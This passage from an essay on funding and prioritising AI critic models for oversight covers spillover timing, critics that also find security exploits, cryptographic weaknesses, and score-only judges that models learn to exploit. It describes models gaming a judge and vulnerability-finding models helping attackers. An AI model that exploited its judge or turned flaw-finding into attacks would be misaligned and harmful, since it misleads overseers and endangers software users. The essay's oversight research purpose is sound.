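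How much spillover is acceptable depends on timing. Forethought recommends comparing the benefit of having a tool earlier with the benefit of the extra time to prepare if nobody builds it. Suppose that AI systems too capable for present oversight would arrive in 24 months, and critics good enough to oversee them in 26. If a programme brought the critics forward by four months and the dangerous systems forward by one, the critics would arrive first, at 22 months rather than 23. If it instead brought the dangerous systems forward by three months, they would arrive at 21 months, still ahead of the critics, and everyone would have less time to prepare.

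### Finding bugs also finds exploits

A critic that finds security flaws can help an attacker as well as a programmer. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 but didn't think CriticGPT was good enough at finding bugs to change the balance between attack and defence.

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. The model had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test a month later with Anthropic's next model, which produced 181 working attacks.

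Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. The ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. For a short time, models had been much more useful to defenders than to attackers, though no one had planned this. Ordinary progress ended that advantage, and it could end a lead in critique just as quickly.

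Defenders also need time to act on what a critic finds. When Carlini and colleagues published their report, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed. The think tank IAPS points out in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that once a developer releases a fix and discloses the flaw, attackers can target anyone who hasn't installed the fix, and hospitals and public utilities often struggle to update their systems.

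Anthropic therefore released Mythos Preview first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but accept that attackers may have the advantage for a while if companies release their models carelessly. They compare such models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers help attackers, but they have become an essential tool for defenders.

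Flaws in cryptography are harder to deal with. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's tests of unreleased models had turned up flaws in certain cryptographic methods used to keep the internet secure. Because the mathematics behind these methods is itself weak, the remedy is to move to newer standards that rest on different mathematics. Both companies had expected their own move to take several years and now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

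Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are also adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks. They defend the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive attempts to break them. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

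This is a good reason to look for flaws, but it also means secrecy can only work for a while. If others are likely to make the same discoveries, restricting access helps only if people use the extra time to replace vulnerable systems.

The danger also depends on what the critic reviews. Attackers can exploit a flaw in software that millions of people run until all of them have updated it. If an AI system has just written a program, a flaw in it does no harm as long as it is fixed before anyone installs the program. Reviewing new AI work is therefore much less risky than searching existing software for flaws. But a critic that can do the first can usually do the second, so developers still have to control who uses it and for what.

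### Proof checkers and score-only judges as alternatives

A funder who wants better oversight could pay for tools other than critics, such as proof checkers or judges that give only scores. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a program that calculates doses of a drug from a child's weight. A proof checker could confirm that the dose never exceeds 10 milligrams per kilogram of the weight entered. A judge might rate the program 0.6. A critic could report that the hospital's form records weight in pounds, so children would receive more than twice the intended dose. A nurse could confirm the unit by looking at the form.

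When people can state exactly what they want, a mechanical checker is more worth developing than a critic, because it stays reliable however capable the model becomes. In the hospital, however, the mistake was an omission from the specification. Critics could be most useful alongside checkers, looking for such omissions. Mechanical checkers also have the spillover problem, because they provide excellent rewards for training generators.

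Discriminators that give only scores are inexpensive and can rate almost anything, but Saunders and colleagues give a reason not to simply train on those scores, even if a discriminator judges better than people with critiques. They draw on Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), who prefer systems that work in steps people can understand to systems trained only on outcomes. The outcome of a long project may take years to observe, so developers will be tempted to reward some early sign of success instead. They would also have little idea how a system trained only on outcomes would behave on new tasks.

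A cheaper judge does not necessarily provide an independent judgment either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised decision models and found that the two kinds of model tended to make the same mistakes. The language models repeated nearly all of the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence.

The main disadvantage of critique is that people have to read it. Training can require millions of ratings, far more than people could give if they had to check a critique for each one. A practical compromise would be to have a score-only judge rate every answer and have people use critiques on a sample, especially the answers the judge scores highest. The sample would show where the model had learned to exploit the judge.

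### Who could act, and how

Forethought, a research organisation, uses the term "differential AI development" for differential technological development applied to AI. This includes favouring safer ways of building AI systems and speeding up their most helpful uses. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends tools for forecasting, negotiation and safety research, among others. Two items on its list would cover critique, which isn't listed separately: AI that checks facts or evaluates how truthful other systems are, and automated safety research.

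Forethought doesn't expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades. Extra funding might speed up products that companies already want by only weeks or months, while neglected applications might arrive years earlier. Companies already want code review, so a donor who funds another code critic may only replace money that a company would have spent anyway. Funding could make more difference for critics of AI safety research, which have fewer paying customers and, judging by the *TASTE* results, need more improvement.

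Forethought suggests collecting datasets of identified errors to build tools that help people avoid serious mistakes. Critics need similar data, such as long pieces of research with flaws that experts have confirmed, and sound research to show when a critic raises false alarms. Funders could pay people to collect this material from failed replications, withdrawn papers and AI research projects whose mistakes came to light later. Forethought expects good datasets to stay useful longer than software built around a particular model, which the next model may make obsolete.

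Companies could also train a copy of each new model as a critic, reward it for flaws that people or tests confirm, and keep the results out of the generator's training. If they gave another copy the same amount of training in generation, they would learn whether critique was further ahead of generation than usual. Academic groups can run this experiment on open models, but only the leading companies can run it on the strongest models.

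These runs would compete with others for computing power. Forethought expects decisions about computing power to matter more as AI takes over research, because they will increasingly determine which applications advance. Before it starts training a new model, a company could pledge a fixed share of its computing power to critics. The pledge would have to exclude checkers used to reward the generator in training, because otherwise the company could meet it with work it would have done anyway.

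When a company releases a model, it could report how well the model critiques as well as how well it generates. A useful report would give the share of known serious flaws that the model finds in its own answers and in other models', the share of its objections that are false, and how many more flaws people find with its help. Comparing these figures with the previous model's would show whether critique was falling behind generation. Forethought notes that benchmarks tend to speed up progress on whatever they measure, because developers treat them as targets. Faster progress is partly the aim for critique, but some of the test flaws would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

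OpenAI has partly adopted such a priority. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) included the aim of improving AI systems' ability to help people evaluate AI. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* describes AI-assisted evaluation as one of three parts of that approach, along with RLHF and automated alignment research. The 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher also relied on AI assistance to evaluate difficult tasks. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi reported that the people he heard from who took alignment seriously had little hope for that plan, though he warned that his sample was biased. They doubted the plan as a whole, not critique in particular.

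In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that models' ability to verify, critique and support human judgement "must scale with" their ability to generate. This commits the researchers to keeping the two in balance, as the argument about misleading answers requires, but not to putting critique ahead of generation.

Governments could also pay for critique. In a proposal for an international AI project, Forethought suggests that governments support helpful capabilities with grants, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone builds it. For example, a government could promise to buy a critic that finds 60% of the serious flaws planted in unpublished safety research while raising no more than one false objection for each true one.

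The same proposal would restrict the training of very large models that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research, which Forethought considers the most worrying capability. A critic that reliably finds mistakes in machine-learning experiments might fall under both the subsidy and the restriction, and the government would then have to choose between them.
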